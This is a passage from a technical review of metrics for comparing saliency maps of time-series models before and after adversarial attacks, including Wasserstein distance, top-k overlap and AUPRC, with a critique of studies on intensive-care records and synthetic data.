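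If a paper computes the Wasserstein distance between unordered sets of saliency scores, the distance measures changes in the size of the scores and ignores changes in their timing. An attack that moved every peak to a different hour without changing its height would produce a distance of zero. Any paper that reports a Wasserstein distance between saliency maps should therefore state which numbers it used as positions and which as masses.

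### Negative scores

Optimal transport needs non-negative mass, but saliency scores can be negative, so Essafouri and colleagues take absolute values before normalising. They acknowledge that this loses the sign. The distance is therefore 0 in the earlier example where an attack turns the only negative score, −5, into +5.

A better solution is to split each map into a positive part, max(Φ, 0), and a negative part, max(−Φ, 0), and compute a distance for each. The score of a drug that lowers the predicted risk can then be matched only with another score that lowers it. In the example, though, the altered map has no negative part, so the original −5 cannot be matched, and the method needs a rule for mass that disappears.

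The running-total formula can also be applied directly to signed scores. If both maps have the same total, the result is a true transport distance, but the transport plan may cancel a positive score against a nearby negative one. A map with +6 in one hour and −6 in the next is then only 6 units from an all-zero map, however important the two readings were. Comparing the positive and negative parts separately avoids this cancellation.

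### Unequal totals

SciPy normalises the weights when their totals differ, so the distance doesn't reflect any change in overall size. That change can be useful to know with integrated gradients, where a drop in the model's output from 0.9 to 0.6 also lowers the total by 0.3. The simplest solution is to report both totals next to the distance.

Other formulas put a price on missing or surplus mass. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), which compares saliency maps for images with known correct answers, adds the difference between the totals multiplied by the longest possible distance:

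EMD = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ + |Σᵢ Φᵢ − Σⱼ Φ′ⱼ| × max dᵢⱼ

where fᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from i to j, and the smaller total limits how much can move. This price is steep. Doubling every score in map A leaves 100 surplus points, which cost 7 steps each, or 700 in total. Moving both peaks to the other half of the series, as in map C, costs only 276. The same work also treats both maps as probability distributions, which always have a total of 1, so the extra term would then be zero.

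Unbalanced transport lets the experimenter set a penalty c for adding or removing a unit of saliency. No unit ever moves more than 2c steps, because removing it and adding a new one elsewhere would give a smaller total penalty. The choice of c therefore determines when a peak counts as moved and when it counts as lost. With c = 3 hours, for example, a peak that shifts by four hours counts as moved, while a shift of ten hours counts as the loss of one peak and the appearance of another.

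### Movement between attributes

The per-attribute sum works best when each attribute keeps its total importance. If every attribute is normalised separately, an attack can shift most of the importance from heart rate to potassium without changing the distance, provided each attribute's pattern over time stays the same. Separate normalisation also weights all attributes equally, so noise in an attribute with scores near zero counts as much as a real shift in the most important one. If an attribute's scores are all zero, they can't be normalised, so its distance is undefined.

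Normalising the whole table keeps the attributes' saliency in proportion. Potassium has 12 of the 77 points in the example table, so its shift adds 0.31 hours to the distance instead of 2. But an attribute's share may then differ between the two maps, and the transport plan has to move the difference from one attribute to another.

SciPy's *wasserstein_distance_nd* accepts points with several coordinates, so it can compute a distance in which mass moves across both time and attributes. Using the column number as a coordinate would be a mistake, because the result would depend on the arbitrary order of the columns. A fixed charge is more sensible:

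d = |t − t′| + λ if the attributes differ, and |t − t′| if they are the same

With λ = 6 hours, moving a score from heart rate to potassium counts as much as moving it six hours within heart rate. λ could be smaller for related attributes, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure. There is no formula for these values, and a low λ makes confusion between attributes look harmless, so it would be best to set them with a clinician before seeing the results.

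### A score from 0 to 1

Distances in time steps are hard to compare across series of different lengths. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, turn the distance into a score by dividing it by the longest distance between any two positions:

score = 1 − W₁ / d_max

They used it on synthetic 64-by-64-pixel images containing T-shaped and L-shaped figures. They took the absolute values of each saliency map, normalised the map and a mask of the figures' pixels to the same mass, and measured the distance between the two. The longest distance in such an image is √(63² + 63²), or about 89 pixels.

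The formula also works with the original map in place of the mask. In a series of eight steps the longest distance is 7, so B scores 1 − 0.84/7 = 0.88 and C scores 1 − 2.76/7 = 0.61. Random reorderings of A average 0.79, so C scores below chance, though readers could easily take 0.61 for moderate similarity. The lowest possible score is 0.33, for a map with all its mass at step 8, because mass in A can travel no further than from its own position to the end of the series. As with top-k overlap, the score is hard to interpret without the chance level. Clark and colleagues included a map of random numbers among their baselines to provide that level.

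Dividing by the longest distance also makes long series look more robust. If every score moves one hour, the result is 0.86 for an eight-hour record and 0.98 for a 48-hour record. This is appropriate only if readers tolerate larger shifts in longer records. A one-hour shift probably matters as much to a doctor in either record, so the distance in hours is the better number to report.

Clark and colleagues wanted a score that is lenient when an explanation highlights only part of the correct region, because a model may need only part of it. This leniency is a weakness when the score is used to measure attacks. Suppose an attack deletes A's second peak and adds its 30% of the total saliency to the first peak, which is two steps earlier. The distance is 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 and the score is 0.91. By this measure, losing one of the two peaks is a smaller change than delaying the whole map by one step.

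### Small moves that matter

A low Wasserstein distance shows that the mass has not moved far, but a short move can be important. Suppose a patient receives a drug at two o'clock, and a high score moves from the heart rate at half past one to the heart rate at half past two. The distance is at most an hour, but the explanation now points to the patient's response to the drug instead of their condition before treatment.

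The running-total formula can be used to check for this, since each difference |Fᵢ − F′ᵢ| is the net mass that crosses one gap. If the event lies between steps 4 and 5, then 28% of the mass crosses it between A and B, and 68% between A and C. The experimenter can report this figure separately or treat the gap as longer than it is. Counting the gap as five steps raises the distances to 1.96 and 5.48. Longer gaps near the onset of a disease would similarly make shifts in the last few hours count for more.

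This works only when someone knows in advance which boundaries matter. In a heart recording, the boundaries between waves fall at different times in each beat, so another program would have to find them first.

### Diffuse background

In a long series, cells that no reader would notice individually can together hold a lot of the mass. For example, a 48-hour record might have one peak that holds 40% of the mass, with the other 60% spread evenly at 1.25% per hour. If an attack leaves the peak in place but moves all of this background into the last 24 hours, at 2.5% per hour, the background moves 12 hours on average and the distance is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 hours. The peak alone would have to move 18 hours to produce the same distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance could make this problem worse, since it gives more weight to long moves.

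The same property appears in research on predicting where people look in pictures. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues explain that a map with widely spread density gets a larger earth mover's distance because all the extra density has to move. They also note that people who compare maps by eye respond mostly to the strongest locations and hardly notice small values. For a general benchmark, they recommend Pearson correlation or a score based on the map's values at the points where people looked.

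The objection applies mainly to large movements of the background. Local noise adds little to the distance, because the mass moves only to a neighbouring hour. If the background alternates between 0.5% and 2% and an attack swaps each pair of neighbours, the distance is only 0.36 hours. By contrast, random changes in the order of small scores severely affected Kendall's tau.

To reduce the influence of the background, an experimenter can set all scores below a threshold to zero before normalising, although this brings back the sharp cut-off of top-k overlap. The experimenter can also cap the ground distance, so that every move beyond a certain length counts the same. With a cap of one step, the result depends only on how much mass moves, not how far. It then equals half the cell-by-cell sum, which is 0.59 for A and B and 0.72 for A and C. A higher cap gives a value between this and the full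 distance, but the running-total formula no longer applies, so the computer has to solve the general transport problem.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping is another common way to compare series that are misaligned in time. It matches every step of one series to one or more steps of the other, in order, and adds up the differences in height between matched steps. Stretching or compressing time adds nothing to the distance. Optimal transport instead keeps the total mass fixed and penalizes only its movement along the time axis.

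With absolute differences, the dynamic time warping distance is 4 points between A and B and 70 between A and C, compared with 118 and 144 for the cell-by-cell sum. The distance between A and B is small because they have almost the same shape. The distance between A and C is larger mainly because C's last peak is at the end of the series, so A's low final scores have nothing similar to match.

A peak with low background on both sides can move any number of steps without increasing the warping distance. If an eight-step map has a score of 1 at step 2 and zeros elsewhere, and the 1 moves to step 7, the warping distance is 0, while W₁ is 5 steps. Free stretching makes sense for two recordings of the same word spoken at different speeds, but saliency maps before and after an attack share the same time axis, so a peak at a different hour marks different data as important. Many implementations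 limit how far a step may stretch, which gives the same kind of tolerance as Kamath and colleagues' window.

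## A test on intensive-care records

Signed top-K overlap, the asymmetrical version that ranks attributes hour by hour, and the Wasserstein distance summed over attributes all come from a study that Razmi and colleagues presented in 2023 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. They used these measures to track how far their attack moved the saliency map towards a chosen target while keeping the prediction the same and changing the record only slightly.

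### Patients and model

The records come from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care data. Each record has 19 attributes, such as heart rate, temperature and glucose, over 48 hours, which makes 912 cells. There are 3,177 positive records and 30,344 negative ones. Razmi and colleagues describe the task as predicting death. Razmi Marani's dissertation, a longer account of the same experiment, describes it once as predicting death and once as predicting heart failure. Death seems more likely, because the existing data set they used was prepared for that task.

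Many of the 912 cells do not hold a real measurement. Razmi and colleagues filled gaps with the attribute's average, replaced outliers, and cut or padded every record to 48 hours. The attack can therefore change values that were never measured, and the saliency map can highlight them.

They also rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1. RETAIN, the model they attacked, scores every zero value as zero, so the map shows no importance for a reading at the bottom of its range. Very low blood pressure is a danger sign in intensive care, yet it would barely show on the map. The original map has this flaw too, so restoring it after an attack would not fix the problem.

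The trained model had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen positive patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen negative one 92% of the time. Its accuracy was 0.86, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57. If the test records had the same mix of classes as the whole data set, always predicting the negative class would have given an accuracy of about 0.91, and the model's scores imply that more than half of its positive predictions were wrong. Many of the maps for positive predictions would then explain mistakes, although this matters little for measuring how far a map moves.

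### Scores relative to a target

Razmi and colleagues turn the overlap measures into ratios in the same way as the Wasserstein distance:

relative score = measure(altered map, target map) / measure(altered map, original map)

A successful attack scores above 1 on the overlap measures because the altered map shares more top cells with the target than with the original. It scores below 1 on the distance measure.

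Suppose K = 10, and the original and target maps share three of their top ten cells, with the same signs. Before the attack, the map shares three cells with the target and ten with the original, so the relative score is 3/10 = 0.3. Suppose the attack then brings in three more of the target's cells and removes five of the original's. The map now shares six cells with the target and five with the original, so the score rises to 6/5 = 1.2, a modest success.

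The next table adds other possible outcomes for the same two maps.

| Altered map | Top cells shared with target | Top cells shared with original | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Partly moved | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Mostly new cells | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Identical to the target | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Close to the target | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Seven target cells, three new ones | 7 | 0 | undefined |
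| One target cell, nine new ones | 1 | 0 | undefined |

When the altered map shares no top cells with the original, the formula divides by zero. This happens whether the altered map nearly matches the target or highlights mostly unrelated cells. Razmi and colleagues give no rule for such records. Leaving them out would discard some of the attack's greatest successes, while treating the score as infinite would make any average useless.

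The score can be misleading even when it is defined. A map identical to the target scores 3.3, but a map that misses two of the target's cells scores 8, because those two are among the three cells that the target shares with the original. A map with eight unrelated cells scores 2, which is higher than the score of the partly moved map that shares six cells with the target. Averaging distorts the results further. If one record scores 2/8 and another 8/2, the two results are mirror images, but their average is 2.1, well within the range that indicates success. Reporting the overlap with the target and the overlap with the original separately would be clearer.

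The relative Wasserstein distance behaves better when the attack works. It is 0 when the map reaches the target exactly, and it sets a minimum on the movement. Let D be the distance from the original to the target, m the distance the map has moved, and r the relative score, so that the remaining distance is r × m. The direct route can't be longer than the detour through the altered map, so D ≤ m + rm, and therefore

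m ≥ D / (1 + r)

A score of 1 thus means the map has moved at least half of D, and a score of 0.5 means it has moved at least two thirds of D, whereas the overlap ratio does not guarantee any minimum movement.

A score of 1 is a poor dividing line between success and failure on all three measures, because a map unrelated to either patient would score close to 1. A random set of top cells overlaps equally with the original and the target on average, so noise that destroyed the map would raise the overlap ratio from 0.3 towards 1 without steering the map towards the target. Razmi and colleagues describe no comparison with random changes of the same size, so a score slightly above 1 would be weak evidence that the attack had steered the map.

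### Larger changes to the record

Razmi and colleagues tested several values of γ, the weight of the attack's penalty for changing the record. A higher γ means smaller changes, and the attack scored better on all three measures as γ fell. Three versions of the attack, which differ in how they preserve the prediction, had very similar scores. They report these results in charts rather than tables, so precise comparison with other work is difficult.

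For the example patient, the attack made a few strong changes, and the contributions of several attributes in the last hours moved from their original values towards the target's. This fits the L1 penalty, which allows a few large edits. It is unclear how strict the limit was in this example, because γ is 0.5 in the text but 5 in the caption.

A less restricted attack does better, as expected, but the result is still a useful check on the measures. If a measure had stayed flat or moved the wrong way as the limit relaxed, that would have been a reason to distrust it. The check is weak, though, because almost any reasonable measure would probably pass it, including the plain top-k overlap that Razmi and colleagues reject.

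γ also doesn't measure how much a record changed. At the same γ, one patient's record may need only a small edit because its saliency map changes easily, while another's needs a large one. The scores would be easier to interpret if they were plotted against the total change in the records. On these rescaled data, a total change of 1 could mean that one reading moved across its whole range or that ten readings each moved by a tenth of their ranges.

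### The effect of K

To study the choice of K, Razmi and colleagues set γ to 0, which removes any penalty for changing the record. Both measures of overlap between the maps before and after the attack depended on K. A chart of where the attack changed the record supports their preference for a small K.

On average, the changes were concentrated in the last hours of the record, where the model's most important scores also lie. The penalty on size was switched off, so it can't explain this pattern. Because the important scores come late, a large K adds near-zero scores from earlier hours, and the resulting matches have little to do with the attack.

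Suppose that at K = 20 an altered map shares 12 top cells with the target and 4 with the original, which gives a relative score of 3. Raising K to 60 adds 40 cells with tiny scores from earlier hours. The attack barely changed those hours, so perhaps 30 of the added cells match the original and 15 match the target. The map now shares 27 cells with the target and 34 with the original, so the score falls to 0.79 and the same attack counts as a failure instead of a clear success.

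For the asymmetrical measure, K applies to each hour separately and can't exceed 19, the number of attributes, so Razmi and colleagues use smaller values for it. Only the hour weights can keep the early hours out of this measure. Even with a small K, every hour contributes its own top attributes, however small their scores are.

How small K should be depends on the model as well as the patients. Important scores may be concentrated in the last hours partly because of the network, since RETAIN's design favours recent visits and the LSTM that Balestra and colleagues tested also favoured the last time steps. With a different model, important scores might be spread over two days, and a K chosen for these records would miss most of them.

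The same concentration makes these records a poor test of the Wasserstein distance's main advantage, which is that it distinguishes short moves from long ones. If nearly all the importance lies in the last six hours of every map, an attribute's scores can move by at most about five hours.

### Cleaning the input or averaging over noise

Razmi and colleagues also used the measures to compare two defences. The first is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. They trained it on unaltered records so that it would learn what normal data look like and remove unusual changes. They then used RETAIN to explain the reconstructed record instead of the incoming one. The second defence, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the record and averages the resulting maps.

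The comparison used 100 records and one version of the attack, with γ set to 0.5. The reported SmoothGrad results are the best obtained, with a noise level of 0.1 and an average over 50 noisy copies. A good defence should lower the two overlap ratios and raise the distance ratio. The autoencoder did better than SmoothGrad on all three.

Razmi Marani reports an advantage of 0.4 for the autoencoder on the top-K measure. If this refers to the relative score, as the other results do, its importance depends on the starting score. A fall from 1.2 to 0.8 would bring the map closer to the original than to the target again, but after a fall from 3.0 to 2.6 the attack would still be successful.

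Razmi and colleagues plausibly argue that the difference arises because the attack makes a few large changes to important readings, which the autoencoder can smooth away using the readings around them. Averaging over noisy copies can't do this, because every copy still contains the attacker's changes. But this reasoning suggests that the autoencoder might do worse against changes spread thinly over many readings, and the comparison covered only one setting of γ.

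The autoencoder could also score well on the measures for the wrong reason. According to the dissertation, both the original and the attacked record pass through the autoencoder, and the maps of the two reconstructions are then compared. An autoencoder that turned every patient into the same average patient would produce two identical maps and look perfectly robust, but the maps would be useless to a doctor. Razmi and colleagues don't report how well RETAIN still predicts from the reconstructed records or how far their maps are from those of the untouched records, and both results would be needed to rule this out.

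In that extreme case, the two maps would be the same, so the distance ratio would also have a zero denominator. A successful defence pushes this ratio towards infinity, and a successful attack can do the same to the overlap ratio. Razmi and colleagues sensibly show medians and quartiles here, since a few enormous values hardly affect them.

They also created the attacked records using RETAIN alone as the target. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could search for changes that survive its reconstruction. The result is therefore good evidence that the autoencoder removes this attack's changes, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who had prepared for it.

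### Missing comparisons and later work

On all three measures, a looser limit helped the attacker and the autoencoder beat SmoothGrad, which makes it less likely that either finding is an accident of one formula. But these matching results give no reason to prefer any of the three measures to the others or to older ones. Razmi and colleagues did not also report plain top-k overlap or a rank correlation, so the experiment can't show that the older measures would have led to a different conclusion.

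No clinician looked at the maps. The case for signed scores and extra weight on the last hours rests on what Razmi and colleagues say clinicians value. A simple test would be to show doctors pairs of maps, ask whether the two maps in each pair would lead them to different views of the patient, and see which measure best predicts their answers.

The results come from one data set and one model. Razmi Marani describes RETAIN as a proof of concept and leaves more advanced attention models to future research. The choice of model could matter a good deal. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compares explanations for recurrent, attention-based and hybrid models on several clinical tasks, including mortality prediction, and describes the best way to explain such models as still unclear.

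MIMIC-III also provides no correct saliency map to compare with. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) therefore masks between 10% and 60% of each patient's data, replaces the masked values with the attribute's average over time, and records how the predictions change. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) uses a similar test on the same mortality task. Disturbing the top 20% of the input lowered one model's prediction by 0.166 when the paper's own method chose the top values, by 0.091 when attention chose them, and by 0.082 when integrated gradients chose them. By this test, attention had missed some of the inputs that mattered most to that model, so an attack that changes an attention map may be changing a map that was already incomplete.

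Later researchers do not seem to have adopted the three measures. The closest successor is a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues on attacking time-series explainers, which shares an author, Li Xiong, with the 2023 study. It includes the random-noise controls that the earlier experiment lacked, but its main results are based on agreement with a reference mask. Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first assessment of how time-series explainers withstand attacks, and they do not cite the 2023 study.

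*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) reports the average Wasserstein distance between attention matrices and adversarial versions of them. It compares attention weights rather than the scores of each medical attribute over time, so it does not independently test the per-attribute distance.

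## Agreement with a reference mask

All the measures so far compare two saliency maps. Most research on time-series explainers instead compares one map with a reference mask, which marks the cells that the map is expected to highlight. The map then works like a detector, and a good map gives high scores to the marked cells and low scores to the rest. An experimenter can measure an attack's effect by scoring the maps from before and after the attack against the same mask.

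### Precision, recall and AUPRC

Suppose the mask marks steps 2 and 4, the two peaks of map A. In map B, a threshold of 8% highlights steps 3, 4 and 5. Precision, the share of highlighted cells that are marked, is then 1/3, and recall, the share of marked cells that are highlighted, is 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 5% adds steps 2 and 6, which raises recall to 1 and precision to 2/5.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines all thresholds into one number. A common way to compute it is average precision, which takes the precision at the rank of each marked cell and averages the results. If there are m marked cells and the j-th of them has rank rⱼ in the map,

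average precision = (1/m) Σⱼ j / rⱼ

The average precision for A is 1. In B, the marked cells rank 3rd and 5th, so the average precision is (1/3 + 2/5)/2 = 0.37. In C, they rank 6th and 8th, which gives 0.21.

Random orderings of eight cells with two marked average 0.43, so B is a little worse than a random map, as it was on cosine similarity and top-2 overlap. The usual figure for chance is the share of marked cells, here 0.25, which would make B slightly better than chance. That figure is accurate only for large maps, because in a short ranking a marked cell often lands near the top by luck. As with top-k overlap, a shift lowers the score much less when the marked cells form a long block.

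The result can also depend on how the area under the precision-recall curve is calculated. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) show that for a single marked cell at rank r, where r is above 1, joining the curve's points with straight lines gives an area of 1/(2r), half the average precision of 1/r. The difference can be far larger for maps with many tied scores, because their curves have widely spaced points and the straight lines between them include precision values the map never reached. On one synthetic data set, an explainer called Dynamask, whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1, scored 0.278 with straight lines and 0.038 with average precision. Leung and colleagues' own explainer scored 0.26 with both methods, so the choice of method changed which explainer ranked first.

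### AUP and AUR

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, the paper that introduced Dynamask, keep precision and recall apart. They rescale each map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1, then average each quantity over all thresholds τ:

AUP = ∫₀¹ P(τ) dτ

AUR = ∫₀¹ R(τ) dτ

where P(τ) and R(τ) are the precision and recall when every cell with a score of at least τ counts as highlighted.

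AUR has a simpler meaning than the formula suggests. A marked cell with a rescaled score of 0.7 counts towards recall at every threshold up to 0.7 and at none above it, so it contributes 0.7. AUR is therefore the average rescaled score of the marked cells. For the example maps, the three measures are:

| Measure | A | B | C | Average for random reorderings of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 1 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
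| AUP | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| AUR | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

None of these metrics would show that a map had become nearly flat. In the earlier example with scores of 12, 15, 12, 14, 12, 12, 12 and 11, the two highest scores are at the marked steps, so average precision is 1. Rescaling stretches the small differences to the full range, so AUP is 0.82 and AUR is 0.88.

In a test by Crabbé and van der Schaar, AUR mainly measured how even an explainer's scores were, rather than the share of important cells it found. They used a known function that adds up the squares of certain readings and ignores all others. Feature occlusion, which replaces a reading and records how the output changes, had an AUP of 1.00 and an AUR of 0.14. Dynamask had 0.99 and 0.58, and they concluded that it identified a much larger portion of the important cells. But feature occlusion gives a score of exactly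 zero to any reading the function ignores, so it had missed hardly any important cells. Its AUR was low because squares vary a lot in size, and after rescaling, one very large score pushes most of the others towards 0.

A map can also get a high AUR by highlighting nearly everything, so AUR is of little use without AUP or AUPRC. In another of their experiments, where a third of the cells mattered, integrated gradients gave 87% of the cells a rescaled score above 0.5. Its AUR was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for Dynamask, but its AUP was 0.56, compared with 0.88. Liu and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which removing one of the training penalties from TimeX++ lowered AUPRC on heart recordings from 0.66 to 0.15 but raised AUR from 0.46 to 0.63.

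"Area under precision" and "area under recall" do not always refer to the same calculations. Ismail and colleagues reported both for time series a year before Crabbé and van der Schaar, but they weighted cells by their saliency and varied the share of total saliency that the highlighted cells held. Their values are not comparable with those above.

### Where the mask comes from

The experimenter puts the signal into synthetic data and therefore knows which cells contain it. Wang and colleagues tested their attacks on three such data sets. In SeqComb-UV, two stretches of 10 to 20 steps in a series of 200 each rise or fall, and the combination determines the class. SeqComb-MV spreads the stretches over four attributes. In LowVar, the class depends on the average level of a low-variance stretch and on which of two attributes contains it.

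Real data seldom have a known correct explanation. For heart recordings, Wang and colleagues marked the QRS complex, the tall spike in a heartbeat, because doctors use it to diagnose the two conduction disorders in the data. Recall is undefined for normal beats and for SeqComb series without a rising or falling stretch, because they have no marked cells.

A mask of this kind shows where the signal is, which may not be the part of the input the model uses. Ismail and colleagues point out that a model may not need all the informative cells to predict correctly. If two stretches carry the same information and the model uses only one, a perfectly accurate saliency map gets low recall. Liu and colleagues give this redundancy as a reason to care more about AUP than AUR. Redundancy affects scores both before and after an attack, but a higher score after an attack still isn't necessarily a sign of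 a more accurate explanation of the model.

For activity sensors (the PAM data) and brain recordings (Epilepsy), Wang and colleagues had no such knowledge, so they marked the top 10% of the map for the unaltered series. This makes the measure a close relative of top-k overlap. When the number of highlighted cells equals the number of marked cells, precision is exactly the top-k overlap of the two maps. Average precision adds partial credit for marked cells that have slipped further down, but the choice of k is back, and in the worked example it matters as much as ever:

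| Top cells of A in the mask | Average precision of B | Average precision of C | Average for random orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Marking one more cell moves B from below chance to well above it.

As with top-k overlap, the score would stay at 1 if A's two peaks swapped places, or if the values in the unmarked cells changed but stayed below those in the marked cells.

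### Noise and attack compared

Wang and colleagues compared random noise with PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard attack aimed only at changing the prediction. Both could change each reading by at most the same amount, and the classifier was a Transformer. Their results include no scores for unaltered series. *TimeX++* reported such scores for the same data sets, and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* repeats them, but they come from separately trained models, so the first column of numbers below gives only a rough baseline. The last two columns show how often the prediction changed to the class the attacker wanted, and the other numbers are AUPRC for TimeX++.

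| Data | Unaltered | Random noise | PGD | Class changed by noise | Class changed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 1% | 85% |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3% | 50% |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 9% | 75% |
| ECG (heart recordings) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 9% | 95% |

AUPRC clearly separates the attack from noise only on LowVar, even though PGD changed the predicted class many times more often than noise did on the other three data sets. The attack succeeded on 95% of the heart recordings, for example, but AUPRC was the same as under noise. The pattern is similar for the other two explainers, TimeX and integrated gradients, whose scores under noise and under PGD differ by at most about 0.03 outside LowVar.

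Wang and colleagues do not explain this difference between data sets, so the reasons given here are interpretation. One possible reason is that the evidence for the new class lies in the same place as the evidence for the old one in some data sets but not in others. In LowVar, two of the three possible wrong classes have their signal in the other attribute. An accurate explanation of those wrong predictions would highlight points outside the mask, so the fall to 0.26 may partly reflect accurate explanations. In the SeqComb data, a wrong class can depend on the same two stretches, with a fall where the original class has a rise. In a heartbeat, the spike is relevant to most diagnoses. An explainer that highlighted the spike in every recording, whatever the prediction, would also score the same before and after any attack.

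Noise alone may also cause most of the drop in score. On SeqComb-UV it seems to lower the explainer's score by nearly half, perhaps because changes of up to a tenth of the series' range obscure a gentle rise or fall over 10 to 20 steps. The QRS spike is much taller than the noise, which would explain why the score on heart recordings hardly changes. PGD also failed on half of the SeqComb-UV series, so the average there mixes successful and failed attacks, but this can't explain the result on the heart recordings.

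Noise and PGD may have produced different maps despite their equal scores. Average precision depends only on the ranks of the marked cells, so two maps can highlight entirely different unmarked cells and get the same score. Telling them apart would require comparing each map directly with the map of the unaltered series, using one of the earlier measures.

AUR would have been misleading here. For integrated gradients on heart recordings, AUPRC fell from 0.42 on unaltered series to 0.20 under PGD, while AUR rose from 0.32 to 0.70. The models again differ, but the rise in AUR fits the earlier examples in which AUR increased as the map became less selective.

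The results for PAM and Epilepsy are less informative because Wang and colleagues report no noise scores for them. Under PGD, TimeX++ scored 0.70 on PAM and 0.66 on Epilepsy. The map of an unaltered series scores 1 by construction, so the maps did change, but on Epilepsy the attack changed only 19% of the predictions.

AUPRC also depends on the classifier. With TimeX++ and PGD on SeqComb-MV, it was 0.48 for the Transformer, 0.43 for a convolutional network and 0.09 for TimesFM 2.5, a large model pretrained on many time series. Only 3% to 5% of the cells are marked, so 0.09 is not far above chance. Without scores for the unaltered series, it is impossible to tell whether TimesFM's maps were already poor before the attack.

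High agreement after an attack doesn't show that the model withstood it either, because the map can stay similar while the prediction becomes wrong. For this reason, Wang and colleagues call stable explanations "a misleading proxy for decision robustness".

### Longer series and scattered importance

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about importance that ends up outside the reference region. Suppose an attack changes every cell of a series by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction favours the wrong class. Let d be the number of cells in the table and |Ω| the number in the region. Under certain conditions, the absolute scores outside the region then add up, on average, to at least

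c × ε × (d − |Ω|)

where c is a constant that does not depend on d. The idea is simple. Each of many outside cells picks up a little importance, and the total grows with the number of cells even if no single score is large enough to notice.

Distances that sum the cell-by-cell differences between maps are hard to compare across series of different lengths. Suppose an attack adds 0.01 to the score of every cell outside a region of ten cells. In a series of 100 steps with one attribute, the changes total 0.9. In a series of 1,000 steps, they total 9.9, which is 11 times as large, although the attack changed each cell outside the region by the same amount.

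Dividing by the number of cells fixes this for the plain sum, but turning the scores into shares does not. The share outside the region is 15% in the short series and 66% in the long one. The Wasserstein distance grows even faster, because more of the mass moves and it moves further. If the region is in the middle of the series, the distance is about 4 steps in the short series and about 166 in the long one, which is still 4% against 17% of the series' length. AUPRC is less affected because it uses only ranks, and the small scores outside the region stay below those inside it here. But its chance level falls from about 10% to about 1%.

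The theorem rests on assumptions that Wang and colleagues argue for but do not measure. A fixed share of the outside cells must have scores that respond to the attack, and the response must not weaken as the series gets longer. This is plausible for an explainer that scores each cell between 0 and 1, but less clear for integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in the model's output. That output doesn't grow with the length of the series, so either the scores per cell must shrink or positive and negative scores must largely cancel. The theorem also requires that the change to the series be neither too small nor too large. Its proof covers a single attack step, whereas PGD takes a hundred or more.

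They justify the main assumption by arguing that the effects of changing many cells at once are unlikely to cancel exactly. This argument applies equally well if the direction of each change is random, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an attack to scatter importance more widely than noise of the same size. That fits the near-identical scores on three of the four data sets. Their experiments never vary series length alone, so how strong the effect is in practice remains unknown.

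## How the measures themselves are tested

Two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same maps. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared one set of explanations using the Jaccard index of the top ten features and Spearman's rho over all features, and found very different patterns. This shows that the choice of measure matters, but deciding which measure is better requires a standard independent of both, such as random noise or human judgement.

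### Random noise as a control

Random noise isn't designed to change a saliency map, so a useful measure should show less similarity after a deliberate attack than after noise of the same size. Kamath and colleagues report results for this test on four image datasets. The table shows how much less similar integrated gradients maps were after an attack than after noise, for ordinarily trained networks. "Window" is the recall form of LENS, which counts a match with a nearby pixel.

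| Images | Top-k attack: plain overlap | Top-k attack: window | Centre-of-mass attack: plain overlap | Centre-of-mass attack: window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, w = 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST, w = 1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Flower, w = 2 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet, w = 3 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The window separates attack from noise better than plain overlap does on ImageNet, but worse on the flowers and the pictures of clothes. On ImageNet, noise alone reduced plain overlap to 0.31, which left the attack little room to reduce it further. On the pictures of clothes, windows around 100 scattered pixels would cover roughly 70% of the image, so nearly all the maps look similar.

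The negative figure means that, measured by plain overlap, the centre-of-mass attack appeared to change the explanations slightly less than noise did. AUPRC did little better on time series. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it clearly separated the attack from noise on only one of four data sets.

A control needs more than one draw of noise. When Kamath and colleagues added the same noise pattern to every handwritten digit, overlap fell to 0.59, compared with 0.75 when they used fresh noise for each image. On the flower images, the fixed pattern reduced overlap less than fresh noise did, to 0.93 rather than 0.82.

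The noise also has to match the attack in more than L∞ norm, since the attack may change only a few readings. A simple solution is to shuffle the attack's changes among the readings, which keeps every common norm the same and randomises only where the changes fall. On real records the shuffle should probably stay within each attribute, since a change that is small for blood pressure may be impossible for potassium.

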